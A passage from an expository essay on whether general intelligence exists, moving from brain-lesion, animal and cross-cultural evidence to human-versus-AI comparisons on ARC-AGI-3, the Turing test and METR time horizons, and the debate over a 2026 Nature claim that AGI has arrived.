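A correlation of −0.30 means that the amount of damage to this network accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the patients' losses. Woolgar and colleagues also excluded people with obvious aphasia, so their study can't settle the dispute about the most severe cases of language loss.

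In a larger study, however, the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network did not predict how many of 12 pattern puzzles patients solved. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Healthy people solved 8.67 puzzles on average and patients with injuries outside the frontal lobes solved 8.07, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients with left frontal injuries solved 7.71 and those with right frontal injuries solved 6.49.

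This is weaker evidence against the network than it seems. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no damage to the network, which left a small comparison group. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured the extent of damage as the share of the injury that lay inside the network, so a tiny injury entirely inside it counts as 100 per cent and a huge one half inside it counts as 50. Woolgar and colleagues measured the volume of damage, which is a better guide to how much of the network a patient has lost. Damage to one part of the network, in the right frontal lobe, did predict scores in the larger study.

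*Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) analysed 241 patients, using a general factor calculated from many tests instead of a single puzzle. It linked that factor to a limited set of frontal and parietal regions and the fibres that connect them.

The studies disagree about the exact regions, but all found that damage to some parts of the brain harms reasoning much more than damage to others. This favours a shared system over a collection of separate skills. However, Kean and colleagues found that the multiple-demand network was active when healthy people looked for hidden rules, but that harder "if-then" arguments did not engage it more than easy ones. People thus seem to have both a shared system that helps with many difficult tasks and specialised systems for abilities such as language and memory. This fits process overlap theory, which attributes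 the general factor in test scores to a few processes that many tests need.

### A general factor in other animals

If the shared system evolved long ago, other species should show signs of it. In several studies, mice that did well on one kind of learning task also tended to do well on others. *A Modular Mind?* reports that a general factor accounted for 23 to 44 per cent of the variance in these studies, and the highest figures were close to those for humans. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) extended the search to pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

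Evidence from primates is less consistent. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* found a small general factor among cotton-top tamarins, a monkey. It compared individuals of one species because comparisons between species can mislead. If one species has better eyesight or is calmer around people, it may do better on every test, and the tests will then correlate even if they require no common mental ability. *A Modular Mind?* reanalysed results from seven primate species and found that differences between individuals mattered very little. The kind of task and the species each accounted for 17 per cent of the variance, which suggests that different species evolved different strengths.

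In 2017 Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed research on other animals and concluded that general intelligence is not unique to humans. They also pointed out that a specialised skill need not be innate. Reading is fast and automatic in practised adults and depends on a particular patch of the visual system, but humans did not evolve to read. So a specialised skill in an adult is not evidence against a general ability to acquire skills.

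Some commentators on the review were unconvinced, including David Shuker and colleagues, who argued that the idea of general intelligence does not help to explain how animal minds evolved. A general factor in animals could also have a different cause from the one in humans. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* raises the possibility that other animals rely more on learned associations, while people are more likely to look for rules. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but described it as only a statistical construct until other evidence supports it. The animal research therefore makes it plausible that several species have a general ability, but doesn't show that the ability is the same in all of them.

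### Toddlers and apes

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues published a comparison of 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the same set of tasks. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as finding a reward after someone moved it, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution someone had demonstrated.

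*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts a study by Herrmann and colleagues in which children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical tasks. On social tasks, the children got about three-quarters right, while the chimpanzees and orangutans got about a third. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a specialised talent for learning from others.

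The comparison has at least two weaknesses. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their development ahead of them. A ten-year-old child would beat any chimpanzee at planning or arithmetic. The apes also had to follow the gestures of another species, while the children interacted with their own.

The tasks may not separate species well either. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on them as the apes. Young ravens also roughly matched the apes. Either these abilities are widespread among animals, or the tests are too coarse to detect the differences.

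Social learning and problem-solving abilities may also evolve together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. In zoos, under similar conditions, the Sumatran animals were better at solving problems. Forss and colleagues suggest that animals with more opportunities to learn from one another face stronger selection for general learning ability.

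### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

The strongest biological argument for general intelligence starts from the similarity between humans and chimpanzees. Their DNA is at least 95 per cent the same, they shared an ancestor about six million years ago, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. But people have learned to farm, compose symphonies, practise law and land on the Moon. Evolution can't have built a separate faculty for each of these activities, since almost none of them existed until recently. So a small number of biological changes must have made a huge range of learning possible, and "general intelligence" is a natural name for that ability.

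One reply is that culture accounts for most of the gap. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of starvation and illness in a part of inland Australia where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The two men had modern equipment and normal human brains, but they ate nardoo, a local fern, apparently without the preparation that makes it safe. They had no time to rediscover what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

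A simple model shows how a small difference in the ability to learn from others can lead to a large difference in how many skills a group has. Suppose each generation learns a fraction *r* of the previous generation's skills and invents one new skill. The number of skills eventually settles at 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 if *r* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Groups with these three values of *r* are equally inventive and differ only in how much they learn from their elders.

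Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees that grow up among people do not become like people. In the 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never said a word. That might only show that chimpanzees are poorly equipped for speech, so in 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned about 130 signs in four years, while many children learn that many words by the age of two.

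Some biological difference therefore lets humans benefit from culture. That difference may well be specialised, but this would not narrow the range of abilities people gain from culture.

The size of the gap also doesn't show that a human level of ability is special. A different kind of mind might learn as widely as people do but more slowly, or learn as well without humans' inherited talents for walking, throwing and outwitting rivals.

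### What schooling and other people supply

An adult's abilities also depend on the culture they grew up in. The Munduruku, an Amazonian people, have no words for exact numbers above about five. Pierre Pica and colleagues reported in 2004 that Munduruku adults could judge which of two large groups of dots was bigger about as well as French adults could, but failed at exact sums with numbers larger than four or five. Exact arithmetic therefore seems to depend on symbols that a culture has to invent and teach. Number words matter less once someone has learned the symbols. S.A. and S.O. made many errors with spoken or written number words but could still calculate with digits.

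Schooling raises scores even on tests meant to measure reasoning. Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, mostly during the 1960s, and districts made the change at different times. In 2012, Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway compared the IQ scores of young men from these districts and estimated that each additional year of school raised scores by 3.7 points.

IQ scores also rose by about three points a decade in many countries during much of the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. At that rate, an average adult from 1930 would have scored in the low 80s by the standards of 1990. A human baseline therefore needs to specify when people were tested as well as which people.

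Tests can also miss people's abilities. In the 1980s Terezinha Carraher and colleagues bought fruit and other goods from child street vendors in Recife, Brazil, and noted how they worked out prices and change. The children got 98 per cent of these sums right. When the researchers later gave them the same sums as written arithmetic, they got 37 per cent right.

This finding is a reason not to rank societies by their scores on one test. Low scores may reflect unfamiliar materials rather than poor reasoning, and years of practice at taking tests may raise scores. Culture may also affect the abilities themselves, not only how people show them, since the Munduruku adults did not have a hidden skill at exact arithmetic.

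### About four things at once

Some limits hardly change with schooling. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind for immediate use, a capacity now called working memory. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the true limit is about four if people can't rehearse the items or group them together.

Practice can get around this limit in one area without raising it in general. In the late 1970s, a student known as S.F. practised repeating strings of random digits for more than 230 hours. His limit rose from about seven digits to nearly 80. He was a keen runner and learned to group the digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. When the researchers switched from digits to letters, his limit fell back to about six.

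The limit also affects reasoning. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people with experience of statistics to interpret graphs in which several variables affected one another. The participants did well with three variables, worse with four, and no better than chance with five. Yann LeCun had this kind of limit in mind when he said that human memory is too small for strong chess.

Writing down the steps helps a great deal. S.A. could compare strings of only three spoken digits, but he got all the unfamiliar multiplications right when he could write down each step. Scientists deal with far more than five variables by writing equations and, more recently, by running computer programs. These tools do not remove the limit, because a person still has to understand the problem a few parts at a time. Some problems may not divide up this way, and people will find those hard however long they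 study.

### Specialists who learned physics

The evidence supports part of the claim by Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues that humans are specialists. Evolution clearly prepared humans for some tasks more than others. People learn to walk, recognise faces and talk with little formal teaching, but most need years of instruction to learn calculus, even though calculus takes far less computation than walking.

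But ordinary specialists do not learn unrelated subjects. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides tens of thousands of seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later, but it can't use that ability to learn unrelated skills. Humans have learned quantum mechanics, which describes particles that our ancestors never had to deal with and that behave in ways people find absurd.

Programming is an even clearer case because it is less than a century old, too recent for evolution to have prepared the brain for it. When programmers read code, most of the processing happens in the multiple-demand network, and the language areas contribute little. A system that evolved for other purposes can therefore take on a new kind of task, as one would expect if part of human intelligence is general.

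Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that it is no surprise people can learn physics and programming, because people invented both subjects, and a subject beyond human ability would never have made it into a textbook. This is a fair point about programming, since people design programming languages to suit human minds. It is weaker for physics, because nobody designed electrons to behave in ways that are easy to understand. Physicists had to fit their ideas to experimental results, and they often succeeded.

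Few people learn quantum mechanics, and hardly any of them are also surgeons and concert pianists. Human achievements belong to billions of people who divided the work. A single adult is competent at everyday tasks and perhaps one or two occupations, and could have learned many others given several years and good teachers. Matching all of humanity's skills at once would be a much harder test for an AI system than any that a person has passed.

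## Comparing people and machines on the same tasks

In February 2015, researchers at Microsoft reported that their program had surpassed human-level performance at naming the objects in photographs. The test, ImageNet, allows five guesses for each picture. All five of the program's guesses were wrong for 4.94 per cent of the pictures, against a human error rate of 5.1 per cent. The human rate came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500. A second volunteer practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12 per cent wrong, a rate that programs had already beaten by 2014.

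So the date when machines reached "human level" at ImageNet depends on which of two people is used as the human benchmark. Later comparisons included many more people, but researchers still had to choose whose performance to use and under what conditions.

### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn every skill people can learn, just as efficiently. This definition builds on Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill and makes human learners the standard.

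The test consists of 135 small games, 25 public and 110 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which a player discovers by moving around and watching what happens. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and assumed only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some pursue goals. They also rejected levels that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

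The score depends on the number of moves. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of moves the AI system takes, then:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the baseline is 20 moves, a system that takes 25 scores 64 per cent on the level, and one that takes 40 scores 25 per cent. ARC Prize stops a run that exceeds five times the baseline, so any slower solution scores zero. A system that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, which can make up for a weaker score on another level, but the score for a game cannot exceed 100 per cent.

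Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth 5/15 of the score and the first 1/15. A player who completes the first three levels at the baseline pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent.

This rule does not count reasoning between moves, however long it takes, so the score measures how much experience of a game a system needs before it can win, not how much computation it uses.

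### How people set the baseline

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each candidate game, each with one attempt, no instructions and at most 30 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, and this is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games.

An individual usually does much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. Overall, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

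In ARC-AGI-3, the baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. On the last level of a hard game, "the median human" may therefore be the median of a minority of players. The first version used a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize changed this because a single lucky choice early in a level could set a baseline that good reasoning could not match.

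OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. The estimate appears beside results for the public games, which are easier than the private ones, so it is not a safe comparison for scores on the private games.

The same gap between the average person and people collectively appears in the earlier ARC tests, which used static puzzles instead of games. *H-ARC* (2024) measured how well online participants did on the original puzzles. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, ARC Prize described testing about 400 people on the harder second version.

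| Test | What the figure counts | Human result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation puzzles | Average participant, three attempts per puzzle | 64.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation puzzles | Puzzles that at least one participant solved | 98.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average participant | 66% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles covered by the pooled answers of five to ten people | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | Attempts that finished the game | 42% |
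| ARC-AGI-3, public games | Average tester's score (OpenAI's estimate) | 48% |
| ARC-AGI-3, all games | Games that at least two people finished | 100% |

People can choose the higher figures to argue that AI lags behind humans, or the lower ones to argue that it has caught up. In the forum post *momom2's shortform*, momom2 called the launch claim "basically p-hacking" because the foundation had chosen a metric that guaranteed high human scores. That is partly right. Selecting the games guaranteed that some people would finish each one, but it did not guarantee the average person a high score, as OpenAI's estimate shows. The foundation also published its selection rule and the results for the public games, so anyone can see what "100 per cent" means.

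### From under 1 per cent to full marks

No leading model reached 1 per cent at launch. In the foundation's revised figures, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 per cent, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20 and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.10. There is a gap between people and machines whichever human figure in the table is used.

The gap closed within six months. On the semi-private games, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard test setup and 99.9 per cent in the one that kept its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In another run, at a higher reasoning effort, it scored 98.6 per cent and beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. On average, it used about half as many moves per level as the baseline.

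ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to still need fewer moves than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games.

ARC Prize's list of results shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent in November and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, but doesn't say which setup produced each score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, points out that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the special setup to reach 100. It scored 70.3 per cent in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. He gave 79 per cent for Fable 5.2, which would put it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup and behind it on the list.

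### What a test setup changes

In the standard setup, the model cannot see its private reasoning from earlier moves, though it can write notes to itself and read them on the next turn. When OpenAI examined that setup in July 2026, the software also deleted the oldest material once the record passed 175,000 characters, which left room for about 40 screens of 4,096 squares each.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and replaced deletion with automatic summaries. These changes gave the model no information about the games, but its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

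The effect was even larger for Astra. In the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected. In the other setup, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of effort, including none.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended the standard setup to OpenAI in July because it treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. The standard setup is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news stories, including TNW's own, that set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. The two scores came from different setups, and the comparable score for Astra was 62.7 per cent.

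The setup that keeps a model's reasoning allows a fairer comparison with people, because the San Francisco players also remembered their earlier thoughts. This feature works for any task, but other additions go further. In another experiment, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built tools to find routes through the maze and predict the patrols. The human players had neither a computer to program nor a notepad, so that result compares Astra with tools to people without them.

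Developers can also design help for particular games. Researchers at Duke University studied three of the public games, then built software around Opus 4.6. With this software, the model's score rose from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at zero on another. The high score reflected what the researchers had learned about the games.

### A test of passing for human

The Turing test compares people and machines directly, since both try to convince a judge that they are human. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

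Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version of this test in 2025 with 284 people, some of them students at the university and the rest paid online participants. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. If judges couldn't tell them apart, they would choose the machine half the time.

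Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73 per cent of its games. The researchers had instructed the model to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that instruction, judges picked it 36 per cent of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time with the instruction and 38 per cent without it. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns a user's statements into questions, 23 per cent of the time.

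The test was well designed for its purpose. The judge always had a real person for comparison, and the ELIZA result shows that the judges were not just guessing. But the human score measures how well people can seem human to strangers in a short chat, which is a narrow skill. Most judges made small talk instead of setting hard problems. GPT-4.5's score also doubled with the instruction, although its abilities were the same. The result is good evidence that a model can pass for a person in a short online conversation, but much weaker evidence about general intelligence.

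### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes about half the time. It uses the time people take as its unit of measurement, rather than having them compete with the machine. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models and looked at how the success rate fell as the tasks got longer.

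In a simple version of the curve they fitted, if *H* is a model's time horizon, its chance of completing a task that takes people a time *t* is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *t* / *H*)

On an illustrative curve, a model with a one-hour horizon would have a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task, 33 per cent for a two-hour task and 80 per cent for a 15-minute task. METR's real curves can be steeper or shallower. In March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Because the tasks changed, the 27-fold difference is only a rough guide to the improvement.

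A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them much faster. It doesn't mean that the model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours, because the tasks tested don't include work such as plumbing.

METR set this scale using professionals who had relevant skills but did not know the particular project, like newly hired contractors. It used only the times of those who succeeded. Less skilled people would have made the models look better. If a task takes an experienced programmer one hour and a beginner five, a model with a 50 per cent chance of completing it has a horizon of one hour on the expert's scale and five hours on the beginner's.

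The rate of progress depends less on this choice. If beginners took five times as long on every task, all the horizons would be five times as long, but they would double just as often. The doubling time would change only if the beginners' disadvantage grew or shrank as the tasks got longer.

### Which people?

These comparisons used San Francisco residents, Californian students, paid online participants and professional programmers, and the results of any of these groups could be called "human performance". *VISTA* (2026) compares one AI system with a different group of people on each of three benchmarks: the foundation's testers on ARC-AGI-3, the median of 106 online participants on a set of ordinary video games, and 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree on a test of visual puzzles.

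Education can greatly affect how well people do on a test. GPQA, a 2023 test of graduate-level science questions, has two human baselines. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject got 65 per cent right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, even though they spent more than half an hour on each question and could search the web. A model that scored 50 per cent did better than the people from other fields but worse than those trained in the subject.

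Majumdar's objection to the bare word "human" is much weaker once researchers name the group they mean, as Google DeepMind does in its framework by proposing to test a broad sample of adults. The choice of group also matters less as models improve, because it affects the result only while a model's score falls between the scores of groups that researchers might reasonably choose. A model that scores 90 per cent on GPQA, for example, beats both groups.

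Even a well-chosen comparison group can mislead about breadth if its members change from task to task. Comparing a model with doctors on medicine, lawyers on law and grandmasters on chess holds it to a combination of skills that no one person has. The model may fail all three comparisons while knowing far more about medicine than the lawyers and more about law than the grandmasters.

### Effort, practice and tools

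Low human scores can reflect low effort. In the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players could continue for up to 30. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people raced through the games and hardly tried. Players received between $115 and $140 for attending but only $5 for each game they solved. Many who gave up could perhaps have finished with more patience or a larger bonus.

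That would raise the 42 per cent completion rate, but it is less clear that it would change the baseline number of moves, which is based only on people who completed the level. The bonus rewarded players for finishing, not for using fewer moves, and they might have played more carefully if they had known that every move counted. OpenAI says the models are not told how the test scores them either.

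Small changes in the rules also affect scores. In *H-ARC*, the average person solved 47.8 per cent of the evaluation puzzles with one attempt and 64.2 per cent with three. Some participants dropped out, and the three-attempt figure ranges from 55.9 to 68.9 per cent depending on what the researchers assumed about the missing answers. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives motivation, time limits and screen design as other reasons why human scores vary between studies.

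Practice is harder to equalise. ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle that contained only numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The public ARC puzzles use these colours, but the instructions didn't mention them. The model had presumably seen a great deal of ARC material in training, while the human testers had seen none. Private games that differ from the public ones reduce this problem but can't eliminate it, because a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar games.

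Costs differ too. Testing Astra at maximum effort in the better setup cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, but it also estimated that the energy a brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Anyone who claims that AI learns "as efficiently as a human" therefore has to specify whether they mean moves, money or energy.

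### Tasks that suit one kind of mind

A person playing ARC-AGI-3 sees a picture in which shapes and movement stand out at once, while a model receives the screen as thousands of characters of text. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested how much this difference matters with five games that imitate the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.40 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 itself, cleared every level of all five. People's advantage in the number of moves also disappeared.

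The experiment was small, and the translation lost some of the original spatial logic. ARC Prize disputes the general point because the Duke software let a model solve some games in the original format, so the format did not make the games impossible for models. Still, the experiment suggests that much of the gap at launch came from difficulty reading and tracking a picture, and less from a general weakness in working out unfamiliar rules.

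The psychologist Chaz Firestone recommended in 2020 that researchers allow for differences in how people and machines perceive and respond before comparing them. Either may fail a task because of a limit on what they can perceive or how they can respond, even if they have the ability being tested. People do badly at arithmetic if they have to answer in half a second, but this doesn't show that they can't add.

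Task selection can also favour people in a simpler way. ARC Prize discarded games that people could not finish, so people can finish all the games that remain. Someone could just as easily collect 135 tasks that every person would fail, such as multiplying hundred-digit numbers mentally or finding one altered word in a thousand contracts within a minute. ARC Prize's choice suits the test's stated purpose, which is to find things that people can do and AI can't. But neither collection would be a fair sample of all tasks, so the gap between people and AI on either one would be a poor measure of which is more general.

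### Different routes to the same score

As it played, Astra developed a shorthand for its notes, with compact codes for each object's position and the upcoming moves. Few people would play this way. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) studied how people play by having 64 players think aloud during the public games, and collected 144 successful attempts to compare with those of AI models.

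If the question is only whether a system can win unfamiliar games, its method doesn't matter, just as a calculator can add without doing it the way a person does. The method matters when someone uses the score to predict something else. A person who quickly works out a strange game will probably also cope with a new phone or an unfamiliar office, because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. A century of evidence about people supports that inference, but the inference doesn't automatically apply to a system that plays differently from people.

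A system built for one contest is the extreme case. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 per cent, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard setup. The two scores come from different sets of private games, but even equal scores on the same games would not show that the competition entry could also write a contract or plan a holiday, which would have to be tested separately.

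### Beyond the top of the scale

A human scale also doesn't measure anything that people can't do. On ARC-AGI-3, a system that uses half as many moves as the human baseline gets the same maximum score as one that uses a tenth as many. METR's time horizon is undefined for a task that none of its professionals can complete, because there is no human time to record.

A scale based on human performance has an upper limit, but this doesn't make it wrong below that limit. Beyond it, other measures can be used. Chess programs have long been too strong for people, so their developers rank them by playing them against each other. ARC Prize also estimates the fewest moves a player who already knows the rules would need to finish each level, which would be a fixed reference point even if no person ever reached it. The limit matters most for safety, since a machine's most dangerous abilities could be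 ones that no comparison with people was designed to find.

### What a sound comparison reports

Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in 2025 and used it to review 115 existing baselines, many of which had shortcomings. They recommend that researchers report how they recruited participants, what instructions, training, time and payment they gave them, and how they analysed the results. Much of this information is available for the main comparisons above.

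| | ARC-AGI-3 | 2025 Turing test | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 486 members of the public in San Francisco | 284 students and online participants | Professionals with relevant skills |
| Preparation | None, and one attempt per game | Ordinary experience of conversation | Work experience, but no knowledge of the project |
| Time | Up to 30 minutes per game | Five minutes per conversation | Long enough to complete the task |
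| Human figure | Median moves among those who completed the level | Share of games in which the judge chose the person | Typical time of those who succeeded |

Researchers should also give the spread of human scores and say how many people failed. An average of 48 per cent could describe a group in which everybody gets about half the marks, or one in which half the people get nearly everything and the rest get almost nothing. A model scoring 60 per cent would beat everybody in the first group but only half the people in the second. Researchers should describe the machine's test just as fully, including the model's version, setup, tools, cost and number of attempts.

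The ARC-AGI-3 results support the claim that Astra, in a setup that let it keep its reasoning, learned new, self-contained puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical successful first-time player. This is strong evidence that Astra can adapt within such games, and it refutes the claim that AI systems can only repeat solutions from their training data. To support a claim about breadth, researchers would need similar comparisons on many kinds of work, preferably with the same people doing all of them.

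ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

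## What happened when people declared or contracted for AGI

Other people have said that AGI exists, and two companies once made payments depend on it. In each case someone had to apply the term to a particular system, which tests a concept harder than writing a definition does.

### A declaration in *Nature*

Four academics from philosophy, computer science and linguistics concluded in *Nature* in February 2026 that large language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*).

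They start from an informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each area. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but argue that people recognise clear cases without one, for example that a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

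They compare models with individual people, so a model doesn't have to match both the best physicist and the best novelist. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, it also doesn't have to be perfect or work the way a brain does. They set aside the view that not even humans have general intelligence, which they consider coherent but too remote from most discussion of AI. Their argument therefore can't persuade someone like LeCun, who holds that view.

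Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, roughly what Turing had in mind, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. Chen and colleagues say the best models have met the first two tiers, and they don't think a general intelligence needs to meet the third.

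The step from this evidence to general intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor diagnosing an infection because it would account for a patient's fever, cough and shadow on an X-ray. We conclude that other people are intelligent without looking inside their heads, because intelligence best explains how they talk and solve problems. Chen and colleagues want people to judge machines in the same way, with no single test deciding the matter.

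They also answer a series of objections.

| Objection | Reply by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| Models don't set their own goals | An oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent |
| Models make things up | People have false memories and biases too |
| Models have no picture of the physical world | They need only predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
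| Models need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year |

The reply about chess works if general intelligence means breadth, but not if it means adaptability. The two masters may be equally good at chess, but if both took up a new game, most people would bet on the one who learned chess in a year. Under Chollet's definition, the difference in training data would count heavily against the models.

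Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found an inconsistency in the reply about bodies. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to expect a machine to do the physical things that humans do. They could answer that moving one's limbs isn't a *cognitive* task, but that answer depends heavily on which tasks count as cognitive. Packing a car for a family holiday takes planning as well as physical work, and a model that can only describe how to do it has done only part of the task.

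### What good answers can prove

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) accuses Chen and colleagues of begging the question. He distinguishes what intelligence is from how we can tell that a system has it. A fever is evidence of an infection, but it isn't the infection, and it can have other causes. Likewise, good answers may be evidence of intelligence without being what intelligence consists of.

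Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, makes a similar point on Daily Nous with an old thought experiment about a table that lists every possible typed conversation, with a sensible reply at each point. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would succeed at any task a person can do through a keyboard, so it would meet the definition, but nobody would call it intelligent. Nobody could build the table, since even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^300 strings of 100 words, but Maudlin's objection to the definition doesn't depend on building it.

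He is right about the definition. Chen and colleagues could repair it by adding a condition about where the answers come from. On Chollet's definition, for example, the table has almost no intelligence because its builder supplied every reply in advance. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces their argument to functionalism, the theory that minds are defined by how they function. Most functionalists consider a system's internal organisation as well as its answers, so they could exclude the table too.

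A language model is far too small to be such a table, so it has to work out its replies somehow. Maudlin responds that language models merely show that an unintelligent system can give good answers and still be smaller than the universe. His response assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

Maudlin's other argument is stronger. A shopper can usually recognise an apple at a glance, but a glance is less reliable in a shop that also sells good wax copies. If one apple in a thousand is wax, something that looks like an apple is real 99.9 per cent of the time. If half are wax, it is real only half the time. Maudlin concludes that the same performance is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine, because engineers built it to produce such performances and it didn't grow up or go to school. That seems correct, but the shopper can also test the apple by biting it.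 The equivalent test for AI models is a problem unlike anything in their training data, and they have solved many of those.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we don't need intelligence to explain what language models do. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, but engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this mechanism accounts for everything the models do. By the same reasoning, humans would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. "Predicting text" also explains little, since predicting the last line of a new proof may require working out the proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four academics, told Johnson that nobody understands why the training worked so well.

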